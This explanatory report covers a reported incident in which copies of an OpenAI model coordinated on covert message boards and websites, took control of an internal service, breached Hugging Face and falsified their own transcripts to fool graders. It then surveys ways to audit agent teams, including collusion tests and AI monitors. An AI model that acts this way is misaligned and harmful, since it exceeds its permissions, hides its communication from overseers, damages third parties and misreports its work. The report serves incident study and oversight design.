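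| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | An internal service fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI repairs and rebuilds the service, which also clears the board |
| 7 July | – | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
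| 19 July | A security alert points to unusual account activity | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI noticed on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. The agents had been writing to the new board for almost eleven days.

People at OpenAI had seen earlier boards at least twice. The responders of 27 June connected one to ExploitGym, the test that later led to the intrusion. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage either didn't know about the board or didn't understand why communication between the agents mattered. They treated the event as a security fault. Their repairs closed the routes the agents had used but did not change what had led the agents to look for them. The agents still had impossible tasks,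 long budgets and a tendency to look for each other, and they found another channel a day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI also blames its procedures. They didn't make clear when to escalate strange behaviour by a model, which teams had to respond or who could stop a run. Such behaviour didn't fit OpenAI's categories for safety or security incidents. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

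Automated monitors that read models' chains of thought were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it in hindsight and has expanded the system since the incident. As the alert of 27 June shows, a page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

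### Reconstructing the events in six days

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three two-day visits. The conclusions they could draw changed greatly as they received more data.

On the first visit, at the end of July, they began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and some 150,000 entries from the board. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, because agents had to split large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. About 63,000 entries were separate messages.

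During the second visit, in early August, the investigators tested whether their transcripts covered the incident. They took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. The investigators had been studying a minority of the relevant agents. They were still very unsure at that stage how sophisticated the coordination was.

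For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time by searching for every agent whose transcript mentioned the board. With the earlier ones this made about 1,300. The investigators again traced 100 random messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

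They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The sample gives reasonable support for the first figure, because if the true share were 95%, a sample of 100 would include 99 or more only about 4% of the time. The second figure is less precise, since 93 out of 100 fits a true share anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

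Tracing also helped the investigators understand how the agents divided the work. When a message on the board showed one agent giving another a job, they could check the sender's transcript for what it had read and reasoned beforehand, and the recipient's transcript for whether it did the job or passed it on. Before the third visit, they had assumed that PHASEONE was a phase of some large project. After reading both sides of the exchanges, they realised it was the name of the agent handing out the work.

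The investigators also needed to know the order of events, but the transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the current time, and estimated the times in between. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The tests disproportionately covered stretches where known times were close together, and the worst single error was about nine hours. These estimates can show that one project began before another, but they may be too rough to show which of two agents acted first when a decision took less than a minute.

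There was too much material for the three investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the model use free; it was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. In twelve sweeps, the model searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked parts of it by hand. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

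### Gaps, altered records and an unreliable assistant

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown number ended too early. Agents also communicated outside the main board, although OpenAI estimates that it held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal service. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that anyone had successfully deleted or edited messages on the board, but they couldn't rule it out because agents had gained wider access to OpenAI's systems before the company copied the board on 20 July.

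The transcripts were not entirely reliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, the agent had falsified the record of its actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They knew their search had missed some falsification, including by PHASEONE10841, and careful alterations would have been the hardest to find. The agents' written reasons for altering records were always about the automated grader, but an auditor who relies on the same records can be misled just as easily.

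The published report also omits some information, because OpenAI could remove anything that was not public. OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 verbatim passages of reasoning, so they had to paraphrase many others. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Some of the removals limit what outsiders can check about how the agents divided the work. For example, the agents' budgets helped determine who led and who volunteered for risky experiments, but the report gives them only as "large" or "small".

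Wijk and colleagues also worried that if they treated OpenAI harshly, other companies might not invite outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their claims.

The most awkward limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, also made up about 5% of the agents in the intrusion. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For instance, when an agent had submitted a malicious change under a harmless description, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case in which it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

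Some of their findings are therefore more reliable than others. A person can check a quoted message or a traced assignment in the records. But a claim that something almost never happened, such as an agent thinking about alerting a human, depends on the model having recognised it in transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. Using a different model for the analysis would have given some protection against errors that the analysing model shared with the agents.

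The investigators couldn't run the internal model to see how it would behave in a similar situation. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had described in an earlier post what a full investigation needs. The Decoder reports that this includes the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. The six-day investigation had interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but the investigators couldn't run every model or search the training data.

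### Where the two accounts differ

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and their job did not include confirming its claims. The two accounts cover the same subject but overlap less than a reader might expect.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards | April to late July |
| Main subject | How the agents reasoned and worked together | Security, training and the company's response |
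| Division of work | Assignments traced from agent to agent | A few examples |
| Origin of the behaviour in training | Outside the agreed scope | Covered |
| Missed warnings | Outside the agreed scope | Covered |

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of its own warnings in the same way that the account of the agents' behaviour was checked. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the 6 July rebuild, and had to rely on OpenAI's word that nothing important was missing between 26 June and then.

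Some apparent disagreements come from different definitions. OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message to about 23:00. Both times are probably right, because the agent that founded the board spent seven hours making test entries before it wrote anything meant for others.

A disagreement about altered records is harder to resolve. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors see a different record from the one Wijk and colleagues received, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues say that this is the case. An auditor would have to find out which record each group used and compare the two for the 96 transcripts.

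### What came out later

On 4 September, nine days after the two reports, four researchers published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on a small German volunteer wiki. The agents were supposed to be looking up information on the web, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers think these agents were probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also treats the two episodes separately. If so, copies had organised themselves more than once, this time while working on harmless tasks.

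OpenAI confirmed that agents had used the wiki as a message board. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face. He points out that visits from OpenAI's network addresses came right before the activity stopped. This evidence is circumstantial, but if he is right, OpenAI's report left an important early warning off its list. Days later, independent researchers identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had used, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

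These discoveries do not contradict what Wijk and colleagues found about the division of work in July, but they may change the explanation of how it began. The agents on the July board started their messages with the same two letters. The investigators suggested that the founding agent had picked them up from a name it happened to see. Mowshowitz argues that the wiki explains where the letters came from. If so, the custom was older than the board and began outside the events that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine.

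## What record would let an auditor trace an allocation?

The investigators of the July incident had nearly complete transcripts, but they had to match messages to agents before they could tell who had given work to whom. A message log shows who wrote what and when, but not what work remained at that moment, which agent was responsible for it, or what justified a change. Suppose copy C writes, "B is nearly out of budget, so I'll write the fix." From the log alone, an auditor can't tell whether the fix was B's job, whether B's budget really was low, or who will now do C's original work.

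### Interactions, obligations and evidence

*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record called iCORE that connects what agents do to the work they are still obliged to do. The record consists of two graphs and a map between them.

The cooperation graph stores every visible action and everything an action produces, such as a message, plan, piece of code or test result. Arrows run from each item to the later items that used it.

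The obligation graph lists the units of work. It can grow during the job, because agents often discover new work or split up old work. Arrows show which obligations depend on others. Each obligation also has an assignee, if there is one, and one of eight statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open | Known, but not yet possible to start |
| Ready | Possible to start |
| Blocked | Waiting for a recorded condition |
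| Closed | Carried out |
| Submitted | Waiting for a check, or for other parts of the job |
| Accepted | Passed the check and counts towards the job |
| Rejected | Failed the check |
| Invalid | Unusable under the rules for evidence |

The audit map links each action to the obligations it changed and records the kind of change, such as an assignment or a verification. It also stores certificates, each of which contains a claim, the evidence for it, and the issuer's name. Before the job starts, the developer decides what counts as evidence and who may issue certificates. An agent's private reasoning and unsupported statements about its own ability don't count as evidence. So in the login job, Copy A's remark that it would know the code best would not have justified giving it the security review.

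This record lets an auditor make two checks. The first is for work soundness, meaning that every claim about the work that still matters traces back to a recorded action and valid evidence. The soundness score is the share of obligations that pass, weighted by importance if the developer wishes.

The second check is for assignment stability. The developer declares a value between 0 and 1 for each agent on each obligation, for example its estimated chance of success. If agent a has obligation q, the assignment is stable when

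v(m, q) − v(a, q) ≤ ε

for every other available agent m, where ε is a small tolerance. In other words, no available agent would have been much better. For finished work, the check uses only what the record contained just before the assignment, so an agent's later bad luck doesn't make the choice look wrong. The stability score is again the share of obligations that pass, and the overall quality score is the average of the two.

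### A bug fix with one unsupported reassignment

Suppose three copies are fixing a bug that locks out customers whose names contain an apostrophe. A's job is to find the cause, B's is to write the fix, and C's is to test it.

| Recorded event | Change in the obligations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to log in as O'Brien and gets an error that points to one line of code | "Find the cause" becomes accepted, and "Write the fix" becomes ready | The error message |
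| B claims the fix | B becomes responsible for "Write the fix" | A budget meter in the harness, which shows that B has 60% left |
| C writes that B is nearly out of budget and takes the fix | Responsibility for "Write the fix" moves from B to C | None |

"Test the fix" remains blocked, with C as its assignee. Two of the three obligations have full support, so the soundness score is 2/3.

The stability score depends on the values the developer declared. If those values ignore budgets, all three copies are rated equally good at everything, so every assignment passes and the overall quality is (2/3 + 1)/2, or about 0.83. If the values reflect budgets and C has only 20% of its budget left, B might have a value of 0.9 for the fix and C a value of 0.6. Returning the fix to B would then gain 0.3, well above the 0.05 tolerance that Zhang and colleagues use, so C's assignment fails. If the other two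 assignments pass, stability and overall quality are both 2/3.

iCORE-Audit, a version of the system, intervenes during the job. It would store C's message but leave B responsible for the fix, then send a description of the problem to a copy with authority to repair it. If that copy looked up B's budget, it would find that C had been wrong. C could not improve the score by dropping "Test the fix" from the list, because the software freezes the set of affected obligations before requesting a repair.

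### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues tested iCORE on six small tasks for teams of three agents, such as solving the parts of a sum and merging the results. They planted faults, for instance by deleting evidence or giving work to the least capable agent. A small neural network chose the agents' actions in 540 runs, and the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B chose them in another 108 runs on three of the tasks. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where final performance is the share of the required work that was correct.

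| | No monitor | iCORE, observing only | Best partial monitor | iCORE-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process quality, neural network | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.738 | 0.799 |
| Final performance, neural network | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.671 | 0.789 |
| Process quality, language model | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.683 | 0.850 |
| Final performance, language model | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.495 | 0.667 |

The researchers report that iCORE-Audit beat passive observation by 11.5 and 26.4 percentage points in process quality, and by 15.1 and 31.0 in final performance. Passive observation scored exactly the same as no monitor because it gave the agents no feedback, so these gains show the benefit of intervening, not of keeping a better record. The partial monitors are a fairer comparison, since they saw less but most of them could also intervene. iCORE-Audit beat the best of them by about 6 and 17 points in process quality,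 and by about 12 and 17 in final performance.

The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which balances missed faults against false alarms and is 1 when there are neither. In the language-model runs, a monitor given only the interactions scored 0.95 on unsupported work but 0 on bad assignments, while one given only the obligations scored 0 on unsupported work and 1 on bad assignments. A monitor given the full record scored 1 on both, as it should, because the researchers defined both faults in terms of that record. A language model that judged the recent events scored 0.64 on unsupported work and only 0.03 on bad assignments. A much stronger judge might do better, but it would still lack any information about the agents' abilities that the events didn't contain.

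Most of the benefit came from the evidence check. In neural-network runs with several kinds of fault, final performance was 1.00 with both checks, 0.94 with only the evidence check and 0.69 with only the assignment check.

In all these tests, a small neural network or a very small language model picked actions from a list. The list already included the values and evidence the agents would submit, so neither model had to solve the tasks or decide what would count as proof. In open-ended work, somebody would have to turn sentences like C's into obligations and claims before the software could check them, and that step could introduce errors.

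### Why identical copies pass the stability check

Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate and have different abilities. In one of their tasks, the best agents for maths, searching and coding had success rates of 94% to 96%, and giving a job to the wrong agent made the results clearly worse. But copies of one model have nearly the same value for any given obligation, so v(m, q) − v(a, q) is close to 0 whichever copy has the job, and the check passes almost any allocation. In the login job, it would have passed A as the reviewer of its own code.

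The developer can make the check stricter by including budgets and what each copy has read. iCORE also lets her restrict who may take an obligation, so she can declare that the writer of a piece of code isn't available to review it. Under that rule, A's claim to the security review would have failed. However, the check can only enforce distinctions that somebody thought of beforehand.

A division of work can also pass this check when it is far from the best one, even if the agents differ. In the robot auction that cost 15 instead of 10, each task went to the free robot with the lowest cost for that task. If busy robots count as unavailable, every assignment therefore passes, and the stability score is 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect score limits how much any other permitted assignment could gain, but that limit doesn't cover a swap between two busy robots, because this rule doesn't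 permit one.

A good score also doesn't show what caused a copy to choose as it did. C might take "Write the fix" because it was first on the list and then attach a valid budget reading. The record would justify the assignment, even though the reading had no influence on it. An auditor needs other methods to find the actual cause.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers studying automated failure attribution give a language model the log of a failed job and ask which agent and which step caused the failure. They usually define the cause as the earliest step whose correction would have made the job succeed. Much of their work builds on Who&When, a 2025 set of failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and step. Its shorter logs average 9 steps and its longer ones average 29.

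Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on it:

| Model | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
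| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The exact percentages imply only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 in the last column by a single log. Even so, the models were clearly better at naming the agent than the step. Someone auditing an allocation usually needs the step, because an agent may make a good choice in one message and a bad one in the next. Transcripts from real incidents, such as the one in July, are also much longer than 29 steps.

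Models' internal activity seems to contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of several small models as the models processed the logs. Qwen 7B named the right step in 13% of the short logs when asked directly, but the classifier identified it in 48%. The classifier was trained on labelled logs from the same collection, however, so some of the gain may come from patterns specific to that collection.

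*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model's internal activity. It found the right step in 45% of 124 short logs and 33% of 58 long ones, the best result among the methods compared. These figures come from a different selection of logs than the table's, so they don't show that the method is worse than the models there. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from a user's complaint, when there is one. It reports relative improvements over the strongest rival of 37% on short logs and 14% on long ones, which are not accuracy figures.

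Reported accuracies are much higher under easier conditions. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers created by replaying part of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the position of each error is certain. After training on part of this collection, Jin and colleagues' method found the inserted error in 91% of the remaining cases. The method in *ASCon* (2026) found the right step 64% of the time in its main test, but only 26% and 22% when Jin and colleagues ran it on the short and long logs of Who&When. An auditor who reads that a tool is 90% accurate should therefore ask whether it was trained and tested on the same kind of failure.

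*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that attribution methods do significantly better when they have the full execution trace, and better still when they can replay parts of the run.

These methods also fit allocation poorly because they attribute failures, and the original login job didn't fail. Suppose instead that the new login code had contained a security fault. A claims the review at step 1, writes the faulty line at step 9 and overlooks the fault at step 15. If C would have found the fault, step 1 is the cause, because giving C the review then would have saved the job. If C would have missed it too, which is quite possible for a copy of the same model, the cause is step 9. The log would be identical in both cases, so it doesn't show which step was the cause. Reasonable people might also blame B and C for not objecting, but the usual methods can't, because they choose only among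 the steps that agents took.

### Testing a cause by changing it

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no one can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. In their view, a researcher who blames part of an agent's history should save the system's state partway through the job, change only that part, and let the agent continue.

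A pattern in the logs can mislead an auditor who doesn't compare it with the base rate. In one large collection of attacks on agents, 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks through the responses of outside services, so the fact that 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived that way doesn't show that services are especially dangerous. Similarly, if copy A wrote 80% of a team's code and is as error-prone as the others, about 80% of the faults will be in A's code.

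In the login job, an auditor could restore the job to the moment when A claimed the review, then run it 50 times with A as reviewer and 50 times with C. If the fault survived in 45 runs with A and 20 with C, she could estimate that assigning the review to A instead of C raised the chance of an undetected fault from 40% to 90%, though she still would not know what C would have done in the original run.

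An auditor could also test why nobody objected. One method Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe is to change a message's sender but keep its wording. In an experiment they cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the identical claim appeared in their own earlier reasoning. The auditor could show B and C the same claim to the review under an engineer's name, or an unknown copy's, and see whether they then object.

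Such tests depend on restoring the right state, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model to avoid variation from the model. They restored each state five times, restarting the random number generator from the same value each time. The five restored runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, the restored runs matched the original in all 24 states.

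An auditor who only compared the restored runs would have concluded that her copy of the state was perfect. She would not have found a problem in the final scores either, because they were the same in every run. An exact replay may be impossible if a company runs the model on its own servers, in which case she would have to compare many runs with and without the change. The record should therefore include the position of every random number generator, the exact version of the model and the state of every tool, in addition to the agents' messages.

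### Comparing a team's choices with the best ones

An auditor can also ask about an allocation's regret, which is the difference between the best possible result and the actual one. For the robots whose assignment had a cost of 15 when the best assignment had a cost of 10, the regret was 5.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses regret to look for collusion, where some members of a team coordinate against its common goal. In one test, six agents act for engineers who have to divide up tickets, or short descriptions of work to do. The engineers differ in skills and free time. The agents discuss the tickets, then each claims one or none. The team's score rises with the number and priority of claimed tickets, and falls when an engineer is badly suited to a ticket or two agents claim the same one.

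The researchers also calculate regret for each agent, which is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. They subtract the suspected group's average regret from everyone else's. If the suspects average 0.1 and the others 0.3, the suspects have an advantage of 0.2. A positive number means the suspects came closer to their own best choices than the others did.

To test whether agents would collude unprompted, Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a team a private channel and no instruction to misuse it. The pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, but a language model that read the conversations gave clearly higher collusion scores for only 2 of the 19. The agents might have gained an advantage without revealing it in their messages, but the count of 11 alone is weak evidence that the channel helped them. If it had no effect and each model's advantage was equally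 likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 models, and a count that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

Agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some agents planned in writing to collude and then made ordinary choices, and the measures of messages and actions were only weakly related across the 19 models. An auditor could accuse a team of a plan it never carried out if the record holds only messages, or miss a plan that failed if it holds only the final allocation.

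For identical copies, regret has the same limitation as assignment stability, because every allocation that gives each copy one ticket gets the same score. An auditor could use regret to find a duplicated or forgotten ticket, but not to learn why B got the worst one. Most of Nakamura and colleagues' teams also consisted of copies of one model, but the program gave them different engineers to represent, so some allocations were better than others.

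The method has further requirements that real jobs seldom meet. Somebody must write down the team's goal as a formula, and the auditor must already suspect a particular group. She also needs to know the best possible result. If six agents can each choose one of ten tickets or none, a computer can find it by searching about 1.8 million combinations, but hundreds of agents would produce too many to search. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the team's normal result as the baseline when the best one is unknown, but a team that always divides its work badly would then have zero regret.

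Their advice on prevention applies more widely. They recommend that agents check claims that affect an allocation against shared data instead of simply accepting them from a peer. This reduced the spread of false claims in their tests. In the bug-fix example, C would have had to look at the budget meter before taking B's job.

### Which copy did it?

All of these methods require the auditor to tell the copies apart. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, propose that agents attach an identifier to important actions, such as purchases or requests to an outside service. An identifier might indicate only that some AI agent was involved, or it might point to a particular running copy. Only the second kind is enough for auditing an allocation, since three copies of a model could otherwise have the same label.

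An identifier can lead to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which contains facts about the model, such as test results and earlier incidents, and about the particular copy, such as its goals, permissions and tools. The card can also include whether a person or another agent started the copy, and which people and companies were involved. If every copy's card listed the person or agent that started it, an auditor could follow a chain of delegation back to the person who began the job. But the researchers warned that there was no reliable way to determine when an agent had created another agent, so the chain could have gaps.

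They also propose activity logs, which store an agent's inputs and outputs. Both the company that runs the agent and the companies whose services it uses can keep these logs. The company running the agent has a fuller view of it, since the others see only the requests they receive. If one agent continues another's work, investigators may need to join the two agents' logs. This would have applied in July, when PHASEONE10841 handed its findings to a copy with a bigger budget.

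Shared credentials can undo much of this. If the three login copies use the same key for the company's code store, its log might show that the account "login-bot" changed a file at 14:02, but not which copy made the change. Names that the copies write in their own messages don't reliably identify them, as the impersonation on the July board showed. The harness would have to give each copy its own key, keep the key out of the others' reach, and cancel it when the copy finishes. Chan and colleagues note that unique identifiers may need cryptographic methods to prove where an agent came from. A unique key would still not show whether a copy was entitled to the task it took, just as the signed messages in July did not.

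Users can also run downloadable models on their own computers, where no company attaches identifiers or keeps logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that firms that rent out computing power could help detect large groups of these agents, but a team of three would probably be too small to detect.

### Cost, privacy and records that are complete but false

The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote in their mathematics run would take up about half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Analysing transcripts is much more expensive than storing them. At the July investigation's rate of roughly $300 per transcript, analysing 10,000 would cost $3 million. Structured records might reduce that expense by moving some of the work to the time of the job. In Zhang and colleagues' language-model runs, iCORE-Audit took 3.1 seconds per run instead of 2.7 (17% longer) and used about 13% more input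 tokens. Those figures exclude the labour of declaring obligations, values and rules of evidence for each new kind of work, which is probably the larger burden.

Detailed logs also expose the people the agents work for. As Chan and colleagues point out, if agents handle someone's correspondence and purchases, a log of what the agents do is close to a log of that person's life. Companies had therefore begun to offer business customers services that didn't store inputs or outputs, and one from Google deleted its logs after 72 hours. That is too soon for some audits. The agents in July had been writing to their board for almost eleven days before OpenAI noticed, so only the last three days of logs would have been left.

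Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more information where the risk is higher and limiting who can see it. An investigator might first get statistics, then records without names, and full records only after showing a compelling need. This approach suits task allocation, because an auditor can learn a lot from which copy held each obligation, when it passed to another copy and how much budget each copy had, without reading the customer data the copies were working on. If the copies chose their tasks because of something in that data, however, the auditor would have to ask for it.

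A record can also be complete and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making their checker accept wrong results 65% of the time. The average quality score fell only from 0.818 to 0.812, while final performance fell from 1.00 to 0.70. Every obligation had its certificate, but many of the certificates supported wrong answers. When the researchers instead mixed up the agents' declared abilities, the quality score rose to 0.825 and final performance fell to 0.83. An auditor who looked only at the score would have judged this team the best organised of the three.

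False claims can enter an accurate record through the agents as well. In another of Nakamura and colleagues' tests, several agents repeated the same lie, that a colleague was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the others tended to believe it. A verbatim log of that discussion could show a consistent but false reason for leaving the colleague out, and the repeated statements would add no support if they all came from one source.

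Records kept outside the team offer some protection against false entries. A copy can write that B has no budget left, but it can't change the reading on the budget meter unless it has access to the meter. An outside service's log can confirm that a test ran. Such records would have been useful in July, when some agents falsified their own transcripts. The protection is lost if the agents can also write to the outside record, or if both records take their information from the same copy.

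## Who can carry out the audit?

An auditor needs access to the records, the capacity to understand them, and enough independence to report the findings. The staff who run a team of agents usually have the best access, but they can't read everything the agents write. Other AI systems can read it all, but they may make the same mistakes as the agents. Outside assessors have less reason to protect the company, but they often depend on it for access.

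### How many agents can one person follow?

Even five agents can produce more text than most people would want to check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a study of Magentic-One, a team of an orchestrator and four specialised agents. Researchers asked the team which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, before they answered. At 250 words a minute, reading that log would take about half an hour. If the roughly 63,000 separate messages on the July board were as long on average, reading them would take more than eight weeks of full-time work, not counting the transcripts.

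Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He had earlier co-written a book on agents, largely to argue that they need a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what they do. He thinks no person or group of people could keep track of more than a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He also doesn't want to leave the checking to other agents, and notes that a Google DeepMind paper which favours that approach calls it an important unsolved problem.

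Davenport cites no study for his limit, and the number of agents is only a rough measure of how hard a team is to follow. Ten agents that each run one fixed check and report "pass" or "fail" are easier to supervise than the five that looked up presidents. A ban would also need to define a swarm. In July, OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them formed a group on their own. A law against large teams might have allowed that test. A law that counted every copy running at once would also cover a company whose thousands of agents work for different customers and never interact.

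Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users give up more control to an agent. By that standard, three agents that can do anything without permission may be a bigger problem than a hundred that need approval for every important step.

People can also supervise a large team by checking rules and samples of its work instead of following every step. For example, a program can enforce a rule that no copy reviews its own code, and this is as easy for 10,000 assignments as for three. However, rules cover only problems that somebody foresaw.

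A random sample can turn up problems that nobody expected. If a share p of all assignments is bad, a sample of n assignments includes at least one bad one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of assignments are bad, a person who reads 299 chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. She needs to read about the same number whether the team made ten thousand assignments or ten million. But a sample is a poor way to find a single decisive event. A random 300 of the July board's messages would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of including the one in which PHASEONE[big] asked the older agent for its notes. Samples are better for estimating how common a problem is, provided the reader can recognise it.

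### What a supervisor needs besides time

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

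An auditor who sampled only finished results would have accepted both this answer and the login code. The auditor also has to sample the steps and know enough about the work to recognize a wrong one.

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight. The person must know what the system can and can't do, and must be able to see and interpret what it is doing, to set limits on it, and to step in before a failure grows. They found that developers concentrate on the last, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. The engineer in the login job had such a prompt for the new code, but she could not see that copy B was nearly out of budget when it took on the tests, so she had no reason to withhold approval.

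The engineer might not have needed to read the whole message board to find out. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to work out from video whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one researcher plotted the position of both. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. For a team of copies, a chart of who holds each task and how much budget each copy has left could serve the same purpose. She would have seen within seconds that A held both the coding and the review.

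Someone reading such a chart can still miss errors. The researcher's plot would have looked plausible even if every label had been one video frame off, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that starts counting at 0 and another that starts at 1. Similarly, a chart of budgets and tasks wouldn't show that two copies had misunderstood the same instruction.

The engineer could also decide more in advance. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much of the method to put in an agent's instructions. Short instructions let the agent choose its own method, which made its assumptions easier to see, whereas long ones risked giving away the solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, but long ones made the run more expensive. An engineer who assigns every task herself has little left to audit, but she has done the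 planning she wanted the copies to do. She could instead make only the most important assignments, such as the security review, and let the copies divide the rest.

Staff need authority as well as information. People at OpenAI saw one of the earlier message boards in June, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide beforehand who may halt an agent, cancel its credentials or require it to redo its work, and give those people time and training. Without that authority, time and training, a supervisor may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure that others shaped.

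Employees have the best access of any auditor, but they are judging their own organisation's work and may be reluctant to stop a run that their team designed or that the company has already paid for. Passi and Singh warn that people become complacent about a system that nearly always works, so they are less likely to notice when it fails.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to use one advanced AI agent as a monitor that reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning text in which that agent plans them. A monitor like this doesn't get tired, and a company can run as many copies as it can afford, but adding monitors helps only if they miss different things.

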